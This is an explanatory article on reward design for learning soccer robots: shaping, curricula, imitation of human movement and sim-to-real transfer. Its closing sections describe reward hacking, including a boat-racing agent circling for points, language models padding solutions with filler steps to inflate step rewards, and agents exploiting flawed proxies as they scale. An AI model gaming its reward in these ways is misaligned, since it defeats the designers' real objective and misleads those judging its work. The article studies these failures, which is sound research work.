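Final results were slightly better without some of the shaping rewards, which suggests that these rewards also distort play a little. Unlike potential-based shaping, they reward speed at every step, so they still favour running when a good player would slow down to line up a shot. The reward for approaching the ball may be more useful in the full match because an opponent is trying to reach it first, whereas the opponent in the soccer skill is lying on the ground. The differences were small, and the researchers do not explain them.

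They set all these weights through an extensive search, so a designer with less computing time has good reason to look for training methods that need fewer reward terms.

### Starting near the goal

One option is to keep the goal-only reward and make goals easier to score at first. In the mid-1990s, Minoru Asada's group at Osaka University used this method, which they called *learning from easy missions*, to teach a wheeled robot with a camera to shoot a ball into a goal. The robot received a reward of 1 for a goal and 0 for everything else. It began close to the goal and moved to harder starting positions as it learned.

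Starting a player near the goal and gradually moving it back can make learning much faster. Suppose the pitch has five zones, and a beginner has a 10% chance of scoring from the nearest zone and a 10% chance of moving from any other zone to the next one toward the goal. If it starts in the farthest zone, it needs five lucky moves in a row, so it scores about once in 100,000 attempts. If it instead masters the nearest zone before starting one zone farther back, and so on, it needs only one lucky move at each stage because it already knows what to do afterward. Its first success then takes about ten attempts in each zone, or about 50 in total, plus the practice needed to master each one. Asada's group similarly argued that starting with easy missions reduces learning time from exponential to nearly linear in the size of the problem.

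With only one reward, there are no terms to balance, but the designer's assumptions still enter through the starting positions. A robot that always starts behind the ball, facing the goal, gets no practice going around the ball. Bansal and colleagues' kickers had the same problem when the ball always started in one place.

Easy missions also suit wheeled robots better than humanoids. Unlike a wheeled robot, a humanoid can fall over, so one that starts next to the ball and the goal may score by toppling onto the ball. The OP3 robots learned to roll when rewarded only for goals, even with random starting positions, and starting close to the goal could make rolling easier to discover. The designer would at least have to disallow goals scored while the robot is down, and the robot would still need some way to learn to walk.

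### Learning to walk before learning to dribble

Another option is to keep the shaping terms but introduce them at different times. In *Dribble Master*, Wang, Zhou and Wu trained a Booster T1 to push the ball at a speed and in a direction set by joystick. They found that the rewards for walking and dribbling often conflicted, because walking requires stability and efficient movement while dribbling requires agility and precise touches, some of which upset the robot's balance.

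In the first stage, the ball starts 10 metres away. The robot earns rewards for following a simple rhythmic leg motion, staying upright and getting closer to the ball, but nothing for controlling the ball's velocity. Its simulated camera has twice the normal field of view, which makes the ball easier to find. Once the robot walks and chases the ball reliably, the researchers manually switch it to the second stage. The ball now starts within 2 metres, the rewards for moving it correctly become large, and the camera's field of view narrows to its real width. The researchers also remove the reward for following the leg motion so that the robot can find better ways to touch the ball.

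This order is almost the reverse of Asada's. His robot could already drive but rarely scored, so it started near the goal. The T1 first had to learn to walk, and a distant ball gave it an incentive to walk without the difficulty of touching the ball.

Wang and colleagues compared this two-stage training with a single-stage version in 15 trials of each of two tasks on the real robot. The two-stage policy dribbled to a target in 13 trials and past an obstacle in 14. The single-stage policy succeeded in 5 and 0 trials, respectively, and had trouble walking steadily while controlling the ball. The differences are large even for so few trials. However, the two stages differ in their rewards, starting positions and camera view, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the rewards.

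Jin, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, isolate the timing of the rewards somewhat better. They trained a humanoid to shoot and dribble using a depth camera on its moving head. Normally, the rewards for chasing the ball come first, and those for pointing the head and body toward it grow gradually. When the researchers gave every term its full weight from the beginning, success in simulation fell in all three tasks:

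| Task | Gradual rewards | All rewards from the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty kick | 84% | 62% |
| Free kick | 80% | 55% |
| Slalom dribbling | 70% | 51% |

Both versions trained for the same number of steps, but Jin and colleagues report that the version without gradual rewards also took longer to converge, so more training might close some of the gap.

Staging does not reduce the number of weights. The shooting reward in *DAVIS* still has twelve task terms, with weights from 10 for a goal to 0.5 for a penalty that helps keep the ball in view, plus penalties for things like sliding feet and jerky movement. The designer must also choose when each reward starts, as well as how large it becomes. Jin and colleagues concede that every new skill still needs hand-tuned rewards and stages.

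The first stage can also leave habits that suit only its own task. A robot that has learned a regular walking rhythm may keep to it even when a quick touch is needed, which is why removing the leg-motion reward matters. Conversely, if the ball never starts more than 2 metres away in the second stage, the robot may lose some of its ability to chase a distant one. Including a few distant starts would be an easy safeguard.

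### Learning from human movement

Several groups in 2026 replaced many of the rewards for balance and gait with recordings of people. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Soccer Shooting Skills for Humanoid Robots*, argue that training a robot to move, kick and recover from the kick all at once is unstable because the rewards for these conflict. They first had a Unitree G1 humanoid imitate 13 recorded human kicks, with the ball placed where each recording required it. They then varied the ball's position and added rewards for hitting it.

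In this second stage, the robot still earns rewards for moving like the person in the recording, but no longer for being in the same place, which would have stopped it from following the ball. Five task rewards guide the kick:

| Reward | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Being close to the ball | 1 |
| First contact with the correct foot | 50 |
| Swinging that foot in the correct direction at contact | 50 |
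| Sending the ball toward the goal | 30 |
| Ball speed | 10 |

The design avoids two familiar problems. The robot gets the contact reward only once, so vibrating against the ball adds nothing. The reward for being close to the ball freezes at its current value when the robot makes contact, so kicking the ball away doesn't reduce it. The design therefore doesn't need anything like Hausknecht and Stone's factor of 3.

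Kong and colleagues tested each version with 5,000 simulated shots at a goal 2 metres wide. They also had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, rate from 0 to 10 how human the movements looked.

| Training | Shots scored | Human-likeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure reinforcement learning | 24.9% | 2.0 |
| Imitation and ball rewards together | 72.0% | 6.0 |
| Imitation first, then ball rewards | 99.7% | 8.0 |
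| Imitation first, without the five ball rewards | 4.0% | 8.5 |

The robot in the last row had the most human-looking movement but almost never scored, so imitation can teach a robot how to kick without teaching it to hit the ball. The gap between 72.0% and 99.7% supports the argument for separating the stages, since all versions trained for the same number of iterations.

The recordings bias the robot toward particular kicks. Before a shot, the system picks the recording whose final position is closest to the ball. Each recording is labelled for the left or right foot, and the robot earns the contact reward only with that foot, even when the other would be better. The robot did learn to handle longer distances than its examples covered. In the recordings it started up to 1.3 metres from the ball, while the tests included balls up to 3 metres away.

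### When several skills share a policy

Learning more than one skill creates a conflict between rewards that imitation alone does not remove. A kick should speed the ball up, but a *trap*, which stops an incoming pass, should slow it down. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, Shao, Wang and colleagues therefore switch on only the rewards for the skill the robot has been told to perform.

The researchers also restrict how the robot explores. A first policy learns to follow about two and a half hours of human soccer movement. They compress its actions into a short list of numbers, called a *latent* representation, and train one network to turn that list back into joint targets. A second network, the *prior*, uses the robot's current posture to output the numbers for a natural next movement. Both networks then stay fixed, and the soccer policy learns only corrections to the prior's output. Randomly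 varying joint angles mostly makes a robot fall, but varying these numbers instead produces slightly different human-like movements.

Shao and colleagues tested each skill in 2,500 simulated episodes:

| Training | Kicking | Dribbling | Trapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task rewards without human movement | 94.0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Full method | 97.0% | 89.9% | 83.1% |
| Full method without the prior's suggestions | 94.4% | 89.5% | 94.0% |
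| Full method without transition starts | 95.8% | 87.8% | 98.1% |

Task rewards alone were enough for the robot to learn kicking and trapping but not dribbling, which requires repeated touches without losing balance. The robot dribbled well with the same task rewards when it could also draw on human movement, so learning probably stalled without it.

The full method was worse at trapping than the version without human movement. It tended to block fast passes with an outstretched leg, and the ball bounced too far away. Imitation is unlikely to be the cause, because the version in the last row used the same human movement and trapped best of all. It differed from the full method only in lacking *transition starts*, in which an episode begins in the position where another skill ended. These starts helped the robot switch from dribbling to kicking, raising success from 78.0% to 87.5%, so the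 designer had to balance trapping against smooth changes between the other skills.

*SkillX* reports the same split between trapping and dribbling. Ye, Ruan and colleagues trained a robot to trap the ball, dribble it to three points in turn and then shoot. With task rewards alone, the robot trapped the ball in 99.8% of 1,000 simulated trials but never completed the dribbling. With their full method, it completed the whole sequence in 81.7% of trials.

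Their method uses *adversarial motion priors*. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish human movement from the robot's, and the robot earns a reward for movement the discriminator mistakes for human. If D is the discriminator's output, which training pushes toward 1 for people and −1 for the robot, the reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

The reward for human-like movement is 1 when the movement looks fully human and 0 when it looks fully robotic. The designer does not have to write separate rewards for the knees, hips and arms, but still has to balance this reward against the task rewards.

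Ye and colleagues describe two conflicts between skills. Different skills need different styles of movement, so they give each skill its own discriminator. The same position can also promise a high return when the command is to shoot and a low one when it is to trap, so each skill has its own critic output. Removing these parts affected the full sequence very differently:

| Version | Completed the full sequence |
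| --- | --- |
| Full method | 81.7% |
| One discriminator for all skills | 79.3% |
| One critic for all skills | 65.0% |
| Frequent changes of command from the start of training | 30.4% |

Sharing a discriminator made little difference here, although it made results 8.5 percentage points worse on a shorter task of dribbling and shooting. Sharing a critic did more harm. An apparent conflict between rewards can therefore be partly a problem of estimating them, which adjusting the weights would not solve. Performance fell most when training skipped a stage in which the robot practises each skill for a long time before having to switch between skills often.

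With human recordings, the designer doesn't have to describe a good gait, but someone still has to select and tune the reference movements. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) lists this work as a drawback of imitation, along with the risk of limiting what else the robot can learn. The robot also still needs rewards for the ball. In Shao and colleagues' method, dribbling has four reward terms of its own and kicking has five. One of the kicking terms rewards the robot for standing steadily after contact, with the same weight as the main reward for the ball's velocity. A robot could tap the ball lightly just to start collecting the standing reward, though the high success rate in kicking suggests that this did not happen.

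Imitation can also exclude movements that suit a robot better than a person. The OP3 learned to turn by spinning on the corner of one foot, which was much faster than the manufacturer's hand-written routine. Recordings of human players would be unlikely to include this movement, and a strong imitation reward would discourage it. In the OP3 work, distillation ended once the robot performed well enough, so further training could move away from the distilled behavior. Kong and colleagues kept the imitation reward throughout, so their robot was still rewarded for kicking like a person even where another kick would have worked better.

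## Making learned behaviour survive on real robots

The OP3's spin on the corner of one foot worked on the real robot as well as in simulation. Other movements that earned high rewards in simulation broke the robot's knees or tipped it over. Such failures happen mainly because the reward leaves out something that matters on the real robot, such as damage to the motors, or because the simulator gets the physics wrong, so the same commands produce a different movement on the robot.

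A designer can often tell whether the problem is in the reward or the simulator by comparing how the robot moves in simulation and in reality. If the movements match but the real robot gets damaged, the reward needs another term. If they differ, the simulator is inaccurate, although changing the reward may still be the easiest fix.

### Broken knees and a forward lean

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how learned movements broke gears in the knees of the OP3, a robot that is 51 centimetres tall and weighs 3.5 kilograms. Its hard kicks and energetic gaits sent a shock through the leg whenever a foot hit the ball or the ground. Simulated gears don't break, and the reward had no penalty for shocks, so training favoured violent movements whenever they helped the robot score.

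Haarnoja and colleagues therefore penalised torque, or twisting force, at the knees, but only peaks above 5 newton-metres. Their simulated motors could produce at most 4.1, so the penalty should mainly have discouraged impacts, not ordinary effort. A more realistic simulator might still have needed the penalty, because a training match lasts 50 seconds at most, and a gear that wears out over many matches doesn't reduce the robot's reward in any one of them.

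The penalty's weight was only 0.01. If the penalty counts only the excess over the threshold, an impact that exceeds it by 10 newton-metres for one time step loses the robot 0.1 points. A goal is worth 1,000 points, so a harder kick with that penalty is still worthwhile if it raises the chance of scoring by more than 0.01 percentage points. The penalty matters more for running, where five such footfalls per second would lose the robot 0.5 points, about a fifth of its reward for running forward at 0.57 metres per second. The penalty can therefore make the robot land more softly without discouraging it from shooting. With this penalty and the posture reward described next, the robots rarely broke knee gears and still played well.

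The second failure was a forward lean. Leaning made the simulated robot faster, but the real robot often fell on its front. Haarnoja and colleagues added a reward for staying upright. The robot earned the full reward while it tilted less than 11.5 degrees and none beyond about 23 degrees.

In the full match, a robot running straight at the ball receives 0.15 points per step for each metre per second of speed, and up to 0.02 for posture. Ignoring falls and goals, a lean that loses the whole posture reward increases the total only if it makes the robot at least 0.13 metres per second faster, which is a lot for a robot that runs at 0.57. A smaller lean loses no reward, and the finished robot still leaned forward as it ran, pushing off from the edges of its feet.

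The posture reward kept the policy away from movements that the simulator predicted badly, without correcting the simulator. This is easier than finding the error in the physics, but it also discourages steep leans that the real robot could have managed.

Some problems needed physical fixes. The OP3's hook-shaped forearms sometimes caught on its cables, so Haarnoja and colleagues replaced the forearms with smoother ones. They also fitted bumpers to the torso, modified the hips to spread the load, and covered the pitch with rubber tiles.

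### Varying the simulator

Haarnoja and colleagues moved a real motor back and forth with a known load, then adjusted the simulated motor until it moved the same way. They also had the policy set target angles, while a fast feedback loop in each motor corrected small errors. When they had the policy control the motors' electric current directly instead, transfer to the robot failed.

They handled the remaining differences with domain randomization, drawing new settings for each episode:

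| Setting | Range in training |
| --- | --- |
| Floor friction | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Error in joint angles | Up to 2.9° either way |
| Placement of the motion sensor | Up to 5 mm and 2° off |
| Extra weight on the torso | Up to 0.5 kg, a seventh of the robot's own weight |
| Delay in observations | 10 to 50 milliseconds |

They also pushed the simulated robot's torso every one to three seconds. Policies trained without the random settings and pushes fell every step or two on the real robot and could not score. Because this comparison removed both at once, it doesn't show which mattered more.

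Haarnoja and colleagues varied only a few settings because too much variation can make a policy overly cautious. Suppose a fast turn earns 10 points on a floor with good grip but causes a fall that costs 30 on a slippery one, while a slow turn earns 6 on either. If the robot can't tell the floors apart and a fraction p of them are slippery, the fast turn earns on average

10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p

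This is more than 6 only if p is below 10%. If a designer makes 20% of the training floors slippery as a precaution, the robot learns to turn slowly everywhere, even if the real pitch is never slippery.

A robot that can detect the floor's grip doesn't have to compromise in this way. The OP3's policy received its joint and motion readings from the last five time steps, or an eighth of a second. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, gave a Booster T1 a full second of past observations and trained its network to estimate hidden quantities from them, including the robot's mass and the ball's true position. A policy with such estimates can move more cautiously on one robot than on another.

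Randomization helps only with the differences between simulation and the real robot that it covers. Haarnoja and colleagues did not vary the strength of the OP3's motors, though Wang and colleagues did vary the stiffness and damping of the T1's motors by 5% either way. The OP3's simulated motors always delivered the requested torque, but real motors weaken as the battery drains. The finished policy was so sensitive to battery charge that a robot could play for only 5 to 10 minutes per charge. The OP3's hip joints also worked loose and its angle sensors drifted, so performance dropped quickly without regular maintenance.

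### A transfer that failed

Jonathan Spraggett's April 2023 thesis, *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, also used randomization, but his policies did not transfer. His robot, Bez, is about the size of the OP3. The basic kicking reward added the robot's speed toward the ball to the ball's speed toward the goal, with no terms for torque or posture.

In simulation, the learned kick sent the ball off at 1.3 metres per second, compared with 0.3 for the robot's existing kick, and hit the target in 90% of attempts instead of 40%. But the robot fell in 20% of attempts with the learned kick and never with the old one. The learned walk was ten times as fast as the old walk and had the same 20% fall rate.

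Spraggett retrained the policies with random noise on every simulator setting and sensor reading, a much broader approach than the OP3's. He blames the failed transfer on large differences between the training and test environments. He also found that hand-tuned rewards had produced some movements that were not physically feasible. Either problem could have caused the failure on its own, and the thesis includes no experiment that separates them. A policy that falls in a fifth of its attempts under ideal conditions also has little margin for error.

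### The OP3 in simulation and on the pitch

Haarnoja and colleagues measured the remaining gap between simulation and the real robot with a scoring test. The robot started face down and had 10 seconds to get up and score past a stationary opponent. It scored in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real pitch. If the true success rates were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five, so the test is weak evidence of a gap. The real robot got up and kicked the ball every time, so its misses came from the shot, not from falling.

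They also measured individual movements and compared them with the manufacturer's hand-written routines:

| Movement | Learned, simulation | Learned, real robot | Hand-written, real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking (m/s) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Turning (rad/s) | 3.19 | 2.85 | 0.71 |
| Getting up (s) | 0.73 | 0.93 | 2.52 |
| Ball speed from a standing kick (m/s) | 2.12 | 2.02 | 2.07 |

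The real robot walked slightly faster than the simulated one but was worse at everything else, especially getting up. These differences were small compared with the learned policy's advantage over the hand-written walk, turn and get-up routine. The learned policy's standing kick was no better than the hand-written one, but with a run-up its kick reached 2.77 metres per second. The hand-written kick could not use a run-up because it did not account for the ball's position.

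The turning speeds in the table do not account for falls, because Haarnoja and colleagues discarded and repeated any attempt in which the robot fell. The learned policy fell in 3 of 13 attempts, while the hand-written turn, which they had tuned to stay upright, completed all 10 of its attempts. The learned policy's extra speed would therefore be less useful in a match than the table suggests.

### What penalties cost in agility

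Nobody has measured how much speed the OP3 lost to its torque penalty and posture reward. Haarnoja and colleagues removed other rewards to see what each contributed, but kept these two because the robot needed them for transfer. The best figures come from the Booster T1 that Xu and colleagues trained to shoot. Its reward included penalties for torque, power, jerky movement and slipping feet, among other things. Xu and colleagues saw sharp turns and overly violent kicks during training and tried two ways of restraining them.

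One was to multiply the penalties by a fixed number. The other was to stop trading them against the task reward and set a limit instead:

maximise the average task return, subject to c(s, a) ≤ h at every step

Here c(s, a) is the sum of the penalties for taking action a in state s, and the limit h is 1.5 times the average for a walking robot. The training algorithm enforces this limit only approximately, so it does not guarantee safety.

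| Method | Energy use near the ball (J/s) | Peak turning speed (rad/s) | Peak ball speed (m/s) | Shots scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalties, × 1.0 | 255.8 | 3.21 | 1.41 | 64.8% |
| Fixed penalties, × 1.5 | 185.7 | 2.86 | 1.21 | 43.4% |
| Limit on penalties | 108.6 | 2.13 | 1.05 | 79.5% |

Raising the fixed penalties by half cut energy use by 27%, but the robot scored from a third fewer shots. With the limit, it moved even more gently and scored more often, but the ball moved about a quarter more slowly than under the lower fixed penalties.

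Xu and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the rewards. Just before a kick, the large expected reward for the ball's speed outweighs even very large penalties for jerky movement. A multiplier high enough to prevent this may be too high for the rest of the approach, when less reward is at stake, whereas a limit applies equally throughout. The explanation is plausible, but Xu and colleagues tried only two multipliers and made the comparison in simulation. They did not test whether the fixed-penalty policies would have damaged a real robot or made it fall.

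Recordings of human movement can replace some of these penalties. Wang and colleagues rewarded their T1 for moving like a person, using adversarial motion priors as in *SkillX*. Without this reward, the robot moved aggressively and stepped rapidly from foot to foot as it kicked. These habits earned high task rewards in simulation but were physically implausible. To penalise each habit separately, the designers would have had to notice it first.

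Penalties for falling can also teach a robot not to move, as they did for the OP3s that learned only to stand. Wang and colleagues penalise a fall by 1,000 and staying almost motionless for a second by 100, so the robot can't avoid penalties by standing still.

### Keeping the ball in view

The OP3s in the one-against-one matches received the ball's position from motion-capture cameras around the pitch. A robot that relies on its own camera can lose the ball by looking away, so designers often reward it for looking in the right direction. The recent humanoid projects differ in what they added for the hardware and for the camera:

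| Project | Terms that protect the robot or aid transfer | Terms for seeing the ball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haarnoja and colleagues, OP3 | Knee torque, upright posture | None |
| Xu and colleagues, Booster T1 | Torque, power, joint speed and acceleration, sudden changes of action, slipping feet, collisions | +1 for each step with the ball in view |
| Wang and colleagues, Booster T1 | Joint limits, collisions, feet too close together, sudden head and leg movements | Penalty for the angle between the head's direction and the ball |
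| Jin and colleagues, Noetix E1 | Joint limits, sudden changes of action, unstable posture, collisions, unsafe contact | Rewards for pointing the head at the ball and turning the body to follow |

A reward for watching the ball could produce a robot that watches and never kicks. The weights in Xu and colleagues' reward discourage this. The robot earns 4 points per step when the ball is rolling toward the goal at 1 metre per second, compared with 1 for having the ball in view, and it can earn both at once.

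Robots can also learn to watch the ball without a reward for it. When Wang and colleagues removed the head-direction penalties, their robot still kept the ball in view and kicked it successfully, since it had to see the ball to score. But the ball tended to be near the edge of the picture. The penalties moved it toward the centre, which made the robot more reliable outside the simulator. In an early experiment by Haarnoja and colleagues, an OP3 using its own camera also learned to track the ball, with the same reward as the robots that used motion capture.

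Head movement seems to be essential. Jin and colleagues fixed their robot's head and rewarded it for turning its whole body toward the ball. In simulation, its success rate fell from 84% to zero on penalty kicks, from 80% to 36% on free kicks and from 70% to zero on slalom dribbling. The ball kept leaving the camera's view, and the robot could not find the goal and often fell.

They then tried a simple rule that always pointed the head at the ball's estimated position. It worked about as well as learned head movement for shooting a stationary ball, with 88% success on penalties and 76% on free kicks, but it never completed the slalom. A reward for looking straight at the ball could be similarly unhelpful if weighted too heavily, because it would push the robot toward this rule.

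### Training with bad eyesight

Looking at the ball is not enough if the policy has only ever received perfect positions. Wang and colleagues spent about an hour recording what a real T1's camera detected while a person moved the ball around, then gave the simulated robot the same defects. The typical error in the ball's position was

0.149 + 0.124d metres

where d is the distance to the ball in metres. At 3 metres this is about half a metre. Each position also arrived roughly 0.12 seconds late, and the simulated camera missed the ball 10% of the time even when it was in view and within 7 metres.

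The trained policy combined a second of observations, which cut the error just before a kick from 0.344 metres to 0.186. The robot's foot is about 0.23 metres long, so this improvement can determine whether the foot hits the ball properly. However, the policy's memory is short. In simulation, the robot still kicked the ball in more than 90% of trials when it lost sight of the ball for up to 0.3 seconds just before the kick, but it missed in about 40% of trials when it lost sight of the ball for longer. On the real robot, an interruption of about 0.6 seconds made it stop approaching the ball and start searching.

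Xu and colleagues measured how much noisy perception reduces scoring. They first trained a "teacher" policy with perfect information about the ball, and it scored in 81.1% of simulated trials. A "student" policy that learned to copy the teacher while receiving noisy positions scored in only 52.3%. Further reinforcement learning with the noise raised the student's rate to 79.5%, but this stage also introduced the limit on penalties, so practice with noise may not account for the whole gain. Imitation alone was clearly not enough, because the teacher never needs to search for the ball or approach it cautiously, so a student has little chance to learn either from it.

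### How recent humanoids compare with their simulations

The published tests on real robots are small, and their conditions do not always match those in simulation:

| Robot and task | Simulation | Real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OP3 with its own camera, penalty kick | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| T1 (Wang and colleagues), ball in the front of the field | Up to about 90% | About 80–90%, with 10 trials per position |
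| T1 (Xu and colleagues), shooting | 79.5% | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| E1 (Jin and colleagues), easy penalties | 95% | 26 of 38 (68%) |
| E1, medium penalties | 96% | 28 of 49 (57%) |
| E1, hard penalties | 56% | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| E1, dribbling to a target | 88% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| E1, dribbling past an obstacle | 96% | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| E1, slalom dribbling | 65% | 17 of 28 (61%) |

Wang and colleagues report the closest match. Their robot scored in 60–70% of trials from the harder positions farther back and never fell in these tests. Xu and colleagues' figures are too few to show whether there is a real gap, because a robot with a true scoring rate of 79.5% would score 10 or fewer times out of 15 in about 18% of such tests.

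The E1's drop in success on easy and medium penalties is too large to be luck. Jin and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the depth camera, whose gaps and blind spots their simulator reproduced imperfectly. This fits the larger drop on easy shots, since the simulated robot already missed many of the hard ones. But the real tests used 12 fixed positions on grass and the simulated tests used random positions, so the difficulty levels may not match exactly. A tether or a staff member protected the robot, and the team stopped and restarted unsafe attempts. If those attempts did not count as failures, the reported success rates for the real robot are too high.

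Results on hardware can also look better than those in simulation because the real task is easier. Wang and colleagues rolled the ball across the robot's path at various speeds and found that the real robot succeeded more often than the simulated one. The simulated ball kept a constant speed, while friction slowed the real one and made it easier to reach.

Ball physics matters most for dribbling. If a simulated ball rolls too freely, a policy can learn to push it once and follow, and will fall behind on a real pitch, where the ball soon stops. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, Shao and colleagues slowed the simulated ball's spin by a random amount so that the robot had to keep touching the ball to maintain its speed. They also varied the ball's mass, bounce and friction, added noise to its position and speed, and pushed the robot during training. They report that a real Unitree G1 performed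 the skills with minimal loss of performance. External cameras tracked the ball, so the result covers movement and contact but does not show that the robot could play using its own vision.

### Letting existing software do the walking

A team can avoid many of these problems by learning only some of the robot's decisions. WisTex United, the joint team of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and UT Austin, did this in 2024. Labiosa and colleagues trained their four NAO policies for the team and left vision and joint movements to B-Human's existing software.

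A policy that decides where to walk and when to kick doesn't set joint torques, and the walking software already keeps the movements within what the robot can withstand. The reward can therefore focus on the ball, the goal and the robot's position. Dividing the game into four situations should also make rewards less sparse, because a policy for scoring from near the goal doesn't first have to learn how to bring the ball there.

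Training also takes less computation, because a simulator for such decisions needs to predict roughly where a robot will be after a walking command, not how each foot will grip the turf. Labiosa and colleagues used both a fast, simplified simulator and a more detailed one. Simulation and reality can still differ at this level. If the simulated robot turns faster than the real one, for example, a policy may send the real robot around the ball when an opponent is too close.

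A policy that relies on a robot's existing walking software can move the robot only as well as that software allows. The OP3's learned walk was almost three times as fast as its hand-written one. Wang and colleagues compared their T1 policy with a rule-based strategy that used the robot's built-in walk. Starting 1.5 metres from the ball, the robot with the learned policy kicked it after about 1.5 seconds from any direction, while the rule-based robot needed about 2 seconds when it was already facing the goal and 5 when it had to turn around. A policy that only gives commands to a slow walk could choose a better route to the ball but couldn't merge the last step with the kick.

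WisTex United won seven of its eight matches, which is good evidence that the complete system worked. A team evenly matched with its opponents would do at least that well only about 3.5% of the time, ignoring draws. But the wins do not show how much the reward contributed, because no otherwise identical team played the same opponents with hand-written decisions or a different reward. B-Human's walking and vision may have been better than those of other teams in the division, and hand-written rules decided when each policy took over.

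The team's test on physical robots, in which the system never scored without its midfield policy, comes closer. It shows that the policy was useful in that situation, but one trained with a simpler reward might have done just as well. To isolate the reward's effect, the team would have to retrain the same policy with one reward term changed, keep the rest of the software the same, and repeat the test.

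The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' controller, which Tsinghua University's team used when it won two competitions in 2025, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11. Hand-written rules assigned the robots' roles and activated the learned policy only for the main attacker, when the ball was close and the space in front was clear. At other times the robots used an ordinary walking controller. The score therefore reflects both learned kicking and hand-written positioning, and does not show how much each contributed.

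## Whether the same failures occur outside soccer

A better-documented failure similar to that of the soccer robot that vibrated against the ball occurred in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

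Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, but the mistake was in the task reward R as well as the shaping reward F. OpenAI had used the game's score as the objective, assuming that it reflected finishing the race. The game does not directly reward progress around the course, so rewarding the targets through a potential would have stopped the circling without giving the boat any reward for racing.

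### Paying a language model by the step

A language model learning to solve mathematics problems can receive 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, which is as sparse as a reward for goals. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added a reward for each step of the solution, set by a second model that estimates whether the step is correct. The language model learned to write more steps. In one example, the first five steps earned 4.78 points, but padding the solution with steps such as a single word or an emoji raised the total to 146.42. Models trained this way solved fewer problems than models rewarded only for correct answers.

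Gao and colleagues tried two fixes, and both made training more stable. One replaces each step's score with min(score − η, 0), where η is a threshold, so steps that score above η get no reward and steps that score below it get a penalty. The other rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. Most of these differences cancel when added up, as in potential-based shaping, so extra steps cannot raise the total without limit.

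A reward can also lead a model to use too few steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a calculation that penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as a single long step. The paper proposes valuing a solution by its worst remaining step instead of the sum of its remaining steps, so an extra step can lower the value but never raise it.

Repetition remains a problem in recent work. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps to collect partial credit, and uses a penalty of 0.3 for doing so without reaching the right answer. The penalty works only if the repetition earns less than 0.3, just as a goal reward stops a striker from vibrating only if it is large enough.

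### Stronger learners, worse results

A *proxy* is a reward that stands in for what the designer really wants. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on them. Depending on the task, the largest neural networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest. This table gives one proxy from each task:

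| Task | Intended objective | Proxy | Effect of larger networks on the intended objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging traffic | Short journeys | High average speed | Sudden drop |
| COVID-19 restrictions | Low health, economic and political costs | The same without political costs | Sudden drop |
| Insulin treatment | Low cost to the patient | Low health risk | Gradual drop |
| River Raid, a video game | High score | Surviving with little shooting | No drop |

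Performance on the intended objective got worse with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

In the traffic task, small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose all 20 cars travel at 18 metres per second if the car merges, and the other 19 travel at 20 metres per second if it stays on the ramp. Stopping the car then raises the average speed from 18 to 19 metres per second. But if the stopped car takes 500 seconds to cover one kilometre, the average time over that distance rises from 56 seconds to 72.5, and it rises further the longer the car waits.

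As an agent gets larger or trains for longer, it moves toward the behaviour its reward favours most. Lucy-SKG, the Rocket League agent, moved from prolonging play to scoring, while the agent in the traffic task moved from a useful behaviour to a harmful one. A designer who tests a reward only on a small or briefly trained agent may therefore miss its worst effects.

Checking that the proxy and the intended objective usually rise together isn't enough either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of the cases where the proxy did harm, although the correlation was negative when average speed replaced journey time. They also tested detectors that compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. On at least one task, each detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This task was not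 the same for every detector.

Pan and colleagues chose proxies they knew were flawed, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The other four proxies did no harm at any size the researchers tested.

### When no proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could never mislead. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a reward by doing something its designer did not want. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

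J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy and makes the true objective worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Suppose a soccer team's true objective gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a defeat, while the proxy gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The proxy differs only in scoring draws as defeats, but it can still rank a worse team higher. A team that always draws gets 0.5 on the true objective and 0 on the proxy, while a team that wins 40% of its matches and loses the rest gets 0.4 on both. If the only available policies were always winning, always drawing and always losing, the proxy would be unhackable.

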